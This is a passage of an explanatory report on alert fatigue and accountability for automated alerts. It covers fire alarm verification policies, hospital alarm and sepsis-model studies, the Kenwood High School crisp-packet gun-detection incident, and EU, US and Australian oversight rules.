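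### Fire alarms that no longer bring a fire engine

Fire services have a much older problem with automatic alerts. Burnt toast or steam can set off a smoke alarm in an office or shop, and for decades many British services sent engines anyway. The Scottish Fire and Rescue Service used to attend about 28,000 of these false alarms a year, usually with two engines. False alarms made up almost a third of its work.

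Since 1 July 2023, the Scottish Fire and Rescue Service has not sent crews to automatic alarms in offices, shops, factories and similar workplaces until someone confirms a fire or signs of one. The person responsible for the building has to investigate before calling 999, and control room staff then ask a series of questions. Hospitals, care homes, hotels and private homes still get an immediate response, because people may be asleep there. In a consultation document, the service had also considered two stricter options (Scottish Fire and Rescue Service, 2021). One was to question every caller from non-domestic premises, with no exemptions, and the other was to refuse to attend any alarm at such premises without a confirming 999 call.

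The official figures show a large fall:

| Scotland, year to March | Call-outs to unwanted automatic alarms | All false alarms attended |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 31,404 | 55,953 |
| 2023–24 | 17,088 | 40,382 |
| 2024–25 | 12,189 | 35,476 |

The first two rows come from the Scottish Fire and Rescue Service's statistics for 2023–24, and the third from its *Fire and Safety Incident Statistics 2024-25*. The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, because the old policy still applied for the first three months of 2023–24. Unwanted call-outs fell by 61%, from about 86 a day to 33. This agrees with the service's report on the first nine months, *Fire crews see reduction of 52 false alarm call outs every day*. The total for all false alarms fell by slightly more than the number of unwanted automatic alarms, so staff evidently weren't just recording the same call-outs in another category.

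A service that stops attending most automatic alarms will make fewer journeys, but neither the statistics nor the announcement includes the number of real fires that grew while somebody went to check. A full count would have to include fires in which an automatic alarm sounded first and a call later confirmed the fire, with the time between the two. The service does say that fewer engines driving at speed means less risk to other road users.

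London followed with its own rule on 29 October 2024. In the year to March 2024, the London Fire Brigade (2024) attended about 52,000 false alarms from automatic systems, and it says that fewer than 1% of automatic alarms signal a real fire. Automatic alarms could therefore have signalled up to about 500 real fires that year. Many of those fires would have been in exempt buildings or at night, when the new rule doesn't apply. The figures predate the change, so they don't show how far false-alarm callouts have fallen since.

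London's rule is more cautious than Scotland's. It applies only between 07:00 and 20:30, according to BBC News' *London firefighters to halt automatic alarm callouts*, and it exempts schools, nurseries and heritage buildings as well as places where people sleep. The brigade lengthened the list of exemptions after a public consultation. Under its *Automatic fire alarms policy* (2024), crews still go at any hour when a person calls 999 about a fire. The time limit avoids relying on confirmation at night, when an office may have nobody inside to smell smoke and a passer-by may notice a fire only when it reaches a window.

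Both services now leave the check to someone who can see and smell what is happening. Chicago's reviewer had only a recording. Residents are best placed to confirm a shooting, but sending them outside to look would be dangerous. A second tower or an aircraft can safely confirm smoke detected by a wildfire camera, as staff in Victoria already arrange for the camera at Maldon, but this takes time in remote country.

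### Burglar alarms and skiers' phones

Some police forces treat burglar alarms similarly. Under a policy often called verified response, officers go to an alarm only after a guard, a witness or a camera has confirmed signs of a break-in. Salt Lake City adopted such a policy in 2000. In Britain, signals from two separate sensors in the same building can also count as confirmation. This saves the owner a trip to check the building, but it works only if the same problem, such as a power cut, can't cause false alarms in both sensors.

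The rule shifts the work to alarm companies and owners, who have more reason to fix a faulty sensor when they have to deal with its false alarms. It also delays help when a real burglar sets off an alarm and nobody is nearby to confirm it. Police forces usually make an exception for panic buttons and robbery alarms, since the person who pressed the button may be unable to confirm anything.

Phones that detect car crashes make confirmation harder still. Apple introduced the feature in 2022. If the phone senses what seems to be a severe crash and the owner doesn't respond to a countdown, it calls emergency services and plays a recorded message with the location. The following winter, dispatch centres near ski resorts in Colorado began receiving calls from the phones of unhurt skiers who had fallen or stopped abruptly. Apple later adjusted the software.

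A service can't ignore these calls until a person confirms the crash, because the feature exists for people who are unconscious. A dispatcher can ring back, but an unhurt skier with a phone zipped inside a jacket may not answer either. The location helps somewhat. A phone halfway down a ski run has almost certainly not been in a car crash, but its owner may have hit a tree.

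## Hospital records of staff exposed to many alarms

Hospitals can find out how long an alarm waited for a response, because their monitors store the time of every alarm and researchers have filmed nurses to see when they responded. Fire and police services seldom know how long an alert waited before someone looked at it. Hospital staff also hear alarms for years, whereas the students in the chemical plant experiments saw them for half an hour. Nurses in these studies were slow to answer most alarms, but quick to answer the few that needed action. Doctors and nurse practitioners accepted a smaller share of computer reminders when they got several at once or had already seen the same one.

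### Two and a half million alarms in a month

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. Monitors for 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients for 12 hours would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

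Four nurse researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that warned of dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in six of the monitor's seven views, produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall rate may not describe a typical patient.

Many of the true alarms needed no action either. The alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, was correct 502 times, but 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes reached the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. The alarms for shorter episodes were nuisance alerts, comparable to a correct detection of smoke from a permitted burn.

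Poor settings added to the number of alarms. One patient with a known rhythm disorder had a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the rhythm alarm, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

A quick look at the bedside screen could also mislead staff. The movement of a patient brushing their teeth could look like a dangerous heart rhythm in six of the seven views. The seventh showed a normal heartbeat, but the screen displayed only two.

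Drew and colleagues did not measure how staff responded. They cite a patient's death, widely reported in 2010, after which nobody on the unit recalled hearing the low heart rate alarms. Federal investigators said alarm fatigue had contributed, and they may have been right. But an investigation of one death can't show whether the same nurses would have heard the alarms on a quieter unit.

### Filming the nurses

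For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, for a total of 210 hours in 2012 and 2013. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward needed no action.

The researchers then looked at alarms that might have signalled danger and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and counted the needless alarms from the same child in the previous two hours:

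| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| Ward, 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Ward, 30–79 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| Ward, 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

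In intensive care, responses were slower at each higher level of exposure to needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses became much slower after 80 or more needless alarms. Only 58 of the ward alarms came after that many needless ones, so a few long delays could account for much of the difference.

Bonafide and colleagues studied too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, so some nurses may have responded slowly because another child needed attention. Nurses away from the bedside also learned little from the alarm, because its text message contained only the room number and the word "monitor". By contrast, officers in the Western Australian trial get an image and coordinates.

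The same group then filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a ward, for 551 hours in 2014 and 2015, and analysed several influences on response time together. This time the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses responded more slowly towards the end of the working day. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were critical, and that nurses responded to those in about a minute on average, compared with a typical response time of about ten minutes for all alarms. The researchers suggested that nurses used intuition and rules of thumb to judge which alarms mattered.

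The second study provides better evidence about wards, and it weakens the case that a recent burst of needless alarms slows nurses down. It leaves the question open for intensive care, where the first study found the clearest effect. Slower responses late in the day suggest tiredness, but a nurse at the end of a shift has also heard more alarms in total, and a two-hour count would miss any effect that builds up over a whole day.

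### The same reminder again

Medical record software also sends written reminders and stores whether the clinician accepted each one. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million of these reminders, sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City. A typical reminder recommended a vaccine or a test and appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders.

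Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who averaged five reminders per visit would be about half as likely to accept each one as a clinician who averaged three. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the clinician had already received the same reminder about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

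The effect of repeats fits learned distrust, since clinicians often learn nothing new from a repeated reminder. The lack of an effect from yearly visits is only weak evidence against overload, because a part-time doctor with few visits a year may still have no spare minute on a working day. Reminders per visit are a better measure of overload, because the clinician has to deal with them in the same few minutes, and they had a large effect. The study gives some support to both explanations but can't show which is right. It compared different clinicians, not the same clinician on busy and quiet days, so differences between their patients could explain part of either result.

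Clinicians who received more drug safety alerts per visit accepted more of the other reminders, a finding that simple overload doesn't explain. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a difference between patients that they hadn't measured explains this.

Rejecting a repeated reminder also doesn't prove that a clinician distrusts the reminders. When clinicians rejected a reminder the first time, they rejected later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. But a doctor with a good reason to refuse a test in March may have the same reason in June. Similarly, a reviewer who dismisses the tenth alert from a smouldering debris heap is probably right, unless the fire has started to spread.

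Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people stop responding to an alert because it is no longer new. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in responses followed by a decline, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. Six reminders are too few to rule out the effect, and Embi and Leonard had earlier found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

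A study by Baseman and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues also cite, covered public health messages sent by email, fax or text. These are more like the alerts a duty officer receives by phone than hospital alerts are. With each additional message per week, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41%. Remembering a message is different from acting on it, but an officer who can't remember which ridge the last text was about will have to open it again.

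### An AI alert for sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, introduced a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers published an independent evaluation based on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

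The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If staff had reassessed patients at every high score, rather than just once, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, Healthcare Innovation reports.

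Many of the correct alerts were also redundant. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, only 183, or about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and so gave staff an obvious chance to improve treatment. The yield was similar for the Copenhagen alerts that contradicted a dispatcher.

Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the system would then have missed even more than 67% of sepsis cases. Epic also cited a South Carolina study that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The Michigan evaluation is evidence of a heavy alert load but only indirect evidence of alert fatigue, because it didn't measure how staff responded to the alerts.

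Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

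The new version was better at every site, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts, and a fire district that copied another district's threshold could have the same problem.

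These accuracy figures may be slightly too high. Doctors could see the new model's alerts, and the researchers' definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. But recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small.

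### Do patients do better?

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration. Only six were suitable for its main comparison of deaths. The estimated odds of death were 22% higher with alerts from predictive models than with usual care, but plausible values ranged from 39% lower to 131% higher. These trials are too small and too varied to show whether such alerts save lives.

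A much larger trial, of a system called CONCERN, had a better result. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, and 0.55% of patients died in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Yin and colleagues' main comparison covered only 13,716 observations, so it can't have included the whole trial.

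According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, CONCERN calculates an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses check on a patient. Nurses tend to check more often when something worries them, and the score lets the rest of the team see that worry. A fire service could try something similar with software that detects when an experienced lookout keeps turning a camera back to the same ridge.

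Sepsis alerts have made treatment somewhat faster in emergency departments. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which alerts raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The typical wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In another trial, with 598 patients, the system also notified a pharmacist, and the typical wait fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Notifying the pharmacist may have helped, but waits in that trial were also much longer to begin with, which left more room for improvement.

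### From the bedside to the control room

About 1% of the alarms on the first Philadelphia ward needed action, almost the same share as in the invented fire district. But the nurses had far more practice with alarms that needed action. In the second study, a critical alarm came about once every 11 hours of video, while real fires in the district are days apart. Nurses also find out at once whether they were right, because they can check the patient when they arrive, whereas people who review smoke alerts seldom get that feedback. Fire services therefore shouldn't assume that their staff will pick out the important alerts as well as these nurses did.

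Dispatchers can check an alert more easily than nurses in one respect, because they can open an image without getting up, while a nurse has to walk to the room and may have to leave another child. This should make dispatchers more willing to check, as it did the students who could open a heat image. If the image is unclear, though, the next step is to send a crew, which takes far more resources than a nurse walking to a room.

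Dispatchers on long shifts probably also slow down late in the day. Neither study provides much evidence about how an on-call officer responds to a text at two in the morning, and the first used video recorded only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m.

In Philadelphia, text messages went to the child's own nurse, who knew the patient and knew whose job it was to respond. Other hospital systems alert several people. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the SCREEN trial, which covers 45 wards. In that trial, a sepsis alert goes to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse and a doctor must acknowledge it. The trial compares this arrangement with no visible alert, so it can't show whether several recipients respond better than one.

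If a fire service asks its staff whether they have alert fatigue, they might say no because they don't rely on the alerts. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, said the hospital's alerts weren't effective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

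## Who is accountable for acting on an alert

The nurses in Philadelphia knew which alarms were theirs to answer. An alert to an emergency service, however, may pass through a company, its analysts, a control room and several officers' phones, and everyone along the way can reasonably think that somebody else is dealing with it. Deciding who is accountable starts with what each of them can control:

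| Party | Controls | Usually can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The software, its accuracy and what buyers hear about it | How the agency responds to an alert |
| Vendor's reviewer | Whether an alert goes on to the agency | How many alerts arrive, or whether a crew is free |
| Agency | Which system it buys, who receives alerts, staffing, training and standing orders | The vendor's staffing |
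| Dispatcher | Which crews go, and in what order | How many calls and alerts arrive together |
| Duty officer | Whether and how to respond | Whether the message arrives on time |
| Crew | What it does at the scene | What it hears before it gets there |

The word "responsible" also covers several ideas that are easy to confuse. One is being assigned a task, such as opening alerts on Tuesday night. Another is accountability, which the political scientist Mark Bovens describes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge the answer and impose consequences. A third, narrower idea is legal liability, which means that a court can order someone to pay damages or can punish them.

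Suppose a duty officer whose job is to open smoke alerts sleeps through one, and a house burns down. The fire chief may have to explain to an inquiry why only one person received the alert. The homeowner may still get no money from either, because the law often protects emergency services from such claims.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with friends from football practice. He had been eating crisps. A detector that searches school camera images for guns flagged him as possibly armed. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that staff at Omnilert, the detector's maker, looked at the image, thought it showed something that closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school district.

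According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three officials, one of whom worked with the county police, had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at the teenagers, handcuffed them and found a crisp packet.

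On paper, the district's trained safety staff were responsible for validating or canceling each alert, and only a validated alert was supposed to bring the police. Principals and other staff received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The safety staff reviewed the alert correctly in about two minutes, but the armed response came through someone who had the picture and no part in the decision.

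It isn't clear that everyone knew the rule. The district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. Three days after the incident, she clarified that administrators were expected to work directly with central security staff.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported to the district the following month. The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of its findings. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image, but noticed the cancellation message only after police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general thought that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook that message.

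A cancellation has to reach everyone who saw the alert, which gets harder with each extra recipient. If each of 15 people has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that all of them notice is about 46% (0.95^15). More than half of cancelled alerts would therefore leave at least one person thinking there might be a gun. Most of those people would do nothing, but a call from any one of them is enough to bring the police.

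The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove this. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal had received no training on Omnilert, and that she mentioned in her message to the resource officer that the object might not be a weapon. If so, her doubt did not reach the patrol officers.

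Alert fatigue doesn't explain the principal's mistake well, since she acted on an alert she should have left alone. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports a claim by the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Spread evenly over the district's roughly 175 schools, that is about one per school every two weeks. That is too few to overwhelm a principal, and perhaps too few to make the procedure familiar.

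The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts required a call to the police. Articles including WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* have since presented this as a false positive rate of more than 99%. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because a correct detection may need no response. This would be the case if the software flagged the holstered gun of a police officer visiting a school.

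Most of the inspector general's recommendations concerned things the district controls. The district was to review how many people receive alerts, train school executives and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds the finding that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved. Accountability in Bovens's sense worked here, since an outside body questioned the district and judged its answers, and the district had to reply in writing by 9 January. The district said the report affirmed its internal review, and it adopted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police.

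The inspector general found no racial bias in the software because it analyzes objects and movement and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. Davis doubted the software and questioned whether the principal would have called for help about white students. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with some groups than others. Checking for this would require comparing how often it wrongly flags students of each race who are carrying similar objects.

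### What the students allege

Four current and former students sued on 17 November 2026. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* lists Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the district's head of school safety and police officers as defendants. The claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. The students want damages, and CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they also want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on the suit.

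According to the complaint, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, and the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved an alert. That would explain why ten police employees had the picture before the district's staff had decided anything. The complaint also alleges that the responding officers failed to review the image they had before drawing their guns. Len Kamdang, one of the students' lawyers, told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that the case is about people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment", which is close to how automation bias is defined.

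The suit alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News, but the inspector general reported that she hadn't noticed it. Overriding it would have been a deliberate decision made without authority, whereas missing a text message is an ordinary lapse, and more of the blame would then fall on whoever chose to notify 15 people by text.

Omnilert has apologised. In TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), the company says the school cancelled the alert within about two minutes, the system notified everyone who had received the alert that it was cancelled, and a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled. The district told TMZ that it uses Omnilert in all its schools as part of a "multi-tiered approach" to safety. The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. The police had said in 2025 that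 officers responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had.

These replies are compatible. The software flagged something that looked like a gun, the safety staff cancelled the alert, and the officers went to a report of an armed person. The problem is that each organisation can defend its own part without explaining how a cancelled alert became a police emergency. Omnilert's account also credits human review with the cancellation but does not mention that the company's own staff had reviewed the image first and passed it.

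Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert too but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. He said the district had had no false positives, but he may have meant none that led to a response, since it would be very unusual for a detector never to raise a false alarm.

### A clarinet in Florida

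Human review at the vendor failed more directly at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, in December 2025. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that a ZeroEyes detector mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. Analysts at the company's monitoring centre are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police, but their check did not prevent a "code red" lockdown.

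ZeroEyes was responsible for the first check, but the principal gave the public explanation. She told parents there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. This suggests that the student had been holding the clarinet like a gun, which would make the analysts' mistake easier to understand. Her message also made the student the only person publicly criticised for their behaviour. The district pays $250,000 for the service and did not tell reporters how many of its alerts had been real.

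Like Chicago's gunshot reviewers, these analysts have good reason to forward a doubtful detection. A false alert mostly burdens the school, whereas dismissing a real gun could lead to deaths and a lawsuit against the company.

In January 2025 a student opened fire with a handgun at Antioch High School in Nashville, and Omnilert's detection system never flagged the gun. Two people died, including the shooter. An injured teenager later sued Omnilert, alleging that it knew or should have known that camera placement, distance and lighting could prevent detection. The school district said the shooter was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading, according to the Ars Technica article *School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm failed to spot weapon*. No reviewer or dispatcher could have corrected the miss, because they received no alert. If anyone is legally liable for such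 a miss, it is more likely to be the company that described what the system could do, or the agency that decided where to use it.

### What European law requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

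Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, which here would be the fire, police or ambulance service. The service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Neither article limits how many alerts a person may receive. A dispatcher with 18 smoke alerts and a ringing phone might well lack "necessary support", but a regulator would have to make that argument. Kenwood also shows how a service could comply with the assignment rule and still have the same accident. The district had assigned the decision to suitable people, but someone else set off the police response.

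Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls from people, and systems used to dispatch emergency services or prioritize dispatches. Software like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest detector fairly clearly falls under this entry.

A smoke camera that only notifies a person is harder to classify. It doesn't evaluate calls, and a vendor can argue that a dispatcher does the dispatching. That argument has some support in the Act's preamble, where the reason given for the entry is that the listed systems make decisions in situations critical to life and health. Article 6 also exempts a listed system that doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it performs only a preparatory task.

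The opposing argument is that agencies buy smoke detectors to send crews sooner. If a duty officer approves nearly every alert, the detector strongly influences dispatch, regardless of the procedure manual. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act bases on the vendor's instructions and advertising, so a brochure that promised faster dispatch would weaken the vendor's case. A detector that sends a picture and a location to a person probably falls outside the entry, but it would probably fall inside if it also ranked fires by urgency or recommended how many engines to send.

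Under the Act as adopted, these duties started on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses in Annex III. A service that buys call-analysis software now should therefore plan to comply within a year. The adopted text allows until August 2030 for systems that public authorities have in use before the duties begin.

Someone hurt because of a bad alert would have to claim compensation under a different law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

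### American and Australian rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The main federal rule on government use of AI is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight. Uses presumed to be high-impact include safety-critical functions of emergency services. The memorandum binds the US Forest Service, for instance, but not Cal Fire, Seattle's fire department or Baltimore County's schools, which answer to state and local governments.

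Federal consumer law can apply to a vendor's marketing claims. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Evolv, which makes weapon scanners for school entrances, over allegations that it had overstated how well they distinguish weapons from harmless objects. The settlement gave some school customers the right to cancel their contracts. Omnilert has claimed that its detector distinguishes guns from phones and hand tools, according to The New Republic. The Nashville plaintiff relies on the company's marketing.

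The Supreme Court has ruled that a local government is liable for damages in a federal civil rights case only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employed the person who committed it. Inadequate training can count as a policy if it shows deliberate indifference to people's rights. The missing attendance logs in Baltimore County could therefore matter if the students bring such a claim.

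A 2025 Maryland law had already ordered the state's Center for School Safety to study how best to detect deadly weapons in middle and high schools and how to report them quickly to the police. Judging by what happened at Kenwood, the study should probably also cover how to withdraw a report just as quickly.

Australia has no general AI statute. The federal government's *Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government* requires its agencies to name officials who are accountable for their use of AI, and a second version, in force since December 2025, extends this to individual uses. The policy doesn't bind fire, police and ambulance services run by the states and territories. In 2024 the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework of principles for assuring AI, which each government applies in its own way. New South Wales also has an assessment framework for its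 agencies. A requirement to name accountable officials, like the one in the federal policy, can at least ensure that an agency has chosen someone before it starts using a detection camera.

### The case for human approval

Most of these rules assume that a person should be able to reject the machine's output, and there are good reasons for this. A person can use information that the detector lacks, such as a burn permit or a football practice. Someone who has approved a response can also be asked to explain it. Where a false alarm can send armed police to a school, even a fairly unreliable check can prevent a lot of harm.

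If Engel's figure of 12 false alerts a day is right, Baltimore County's school district gets about 4,400 a year. Since fewer than 1% of alerts required the police, the district's safety staff presumably stop nearly all of the rest. Without them, incidents like the one at Kenwood could have happened several times a day.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system, here the person who does the approving, can end up taking the blame for its failures. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers in a similar way. The operator is the person nearest to the accident but may have had very limited control over it.

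One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators thought the valve had closed because of an indicator light in the control room, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Accounts of the accident focused on the operators' errors, but the panel's designers had given the operators misleading evidence.

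A duty officer could easily end up in the same position. After a bad fire, an inquiry can establish within minutes that the officer received an alert at 2:10 a.m. and didn't open it. It takes longer to establish that the officer had received 300 useless alerts that month, and the vendor and the agency may not want to help.

The person nearest to a failure is sometimes at fault. Kenwood's principal contacted the police through a colleague without checking with the security office, and a principal who knew the rule should have called that office first. If operators could never be blamed, careful operators would get no credit either. Elish's argument allows for this because it is about blame out of proportion to control. Her cases show that such blame occurs, but not how often.

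Official inquiries can also look beyond the individual's mistakes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but it also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against automation complacency. Prosecutors still charged the driver and not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. At Kenwood, the inspector general looked at alert recipients, phones and training, and the students have sued the detection company and the county as well as the principal.

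Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that they assume, with little support, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's errors. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt. A vendor can answer complaints about accuracy by pointing to the human reviewer, and an agency can answer complaints about the tool by promising that a person makes the final decision. Seattle's officials used almost exactly those words when asked about 911 prompts.

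Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision before adopting it, and to provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public, or its representatives, would then review the plan. For a smoke detector, the evidence might include how many real fires the reviewers dismiss in a test and how quickly they answer alerts on a busy day.

Green's criticism applies more strongly when reviewers cannot quickly check whether the system is right. A judge usually cannot do this with a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, but a person looking at a crisp packet often can tell that an alert is wrong. Kenwood's safety staff recognised the error in two minutes, and the chemical plant students made very few mistakes once they could check an alarm. The criticism is harder to answer when the alert is for faint smoke on a hazy ridge or a recording of a bang.

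A strict rule could also leave a small rural fire service with no detector at all, because it may be unable to afford a trial before it buys four cameras. Sharing evidence between services would help if their cameras, weather and staffing were similar. Green might reply that a service that can't find out whether its reviewers catch errors shouldn't tell the public that they do, which seems right even if the service goes ahead without a trial.

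### A true alert that nobody opened

The recipients of the Kenwood alert should have ignored it. It is harder to hold anyone accountable when nobody reads an alert about a real fire, particularly if the alert went to a group. Sonoma County copied its alerts to about 32 addresses and phone numbers, and Pano AI notifies all the response partners at once.

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, and one speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Eighty-five percent of the students who thought only they could hear it went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. If five such people had really been listening, and each had independently had a 31% chance of acting, the probability that at least one would have gone for help is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, about the same as for one student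 who thought no one else could hear. The effect may be smaller for duty officers, who are trained and paid to respond, but when a whole group gets the same text, each officer can also assume that someone else will act.

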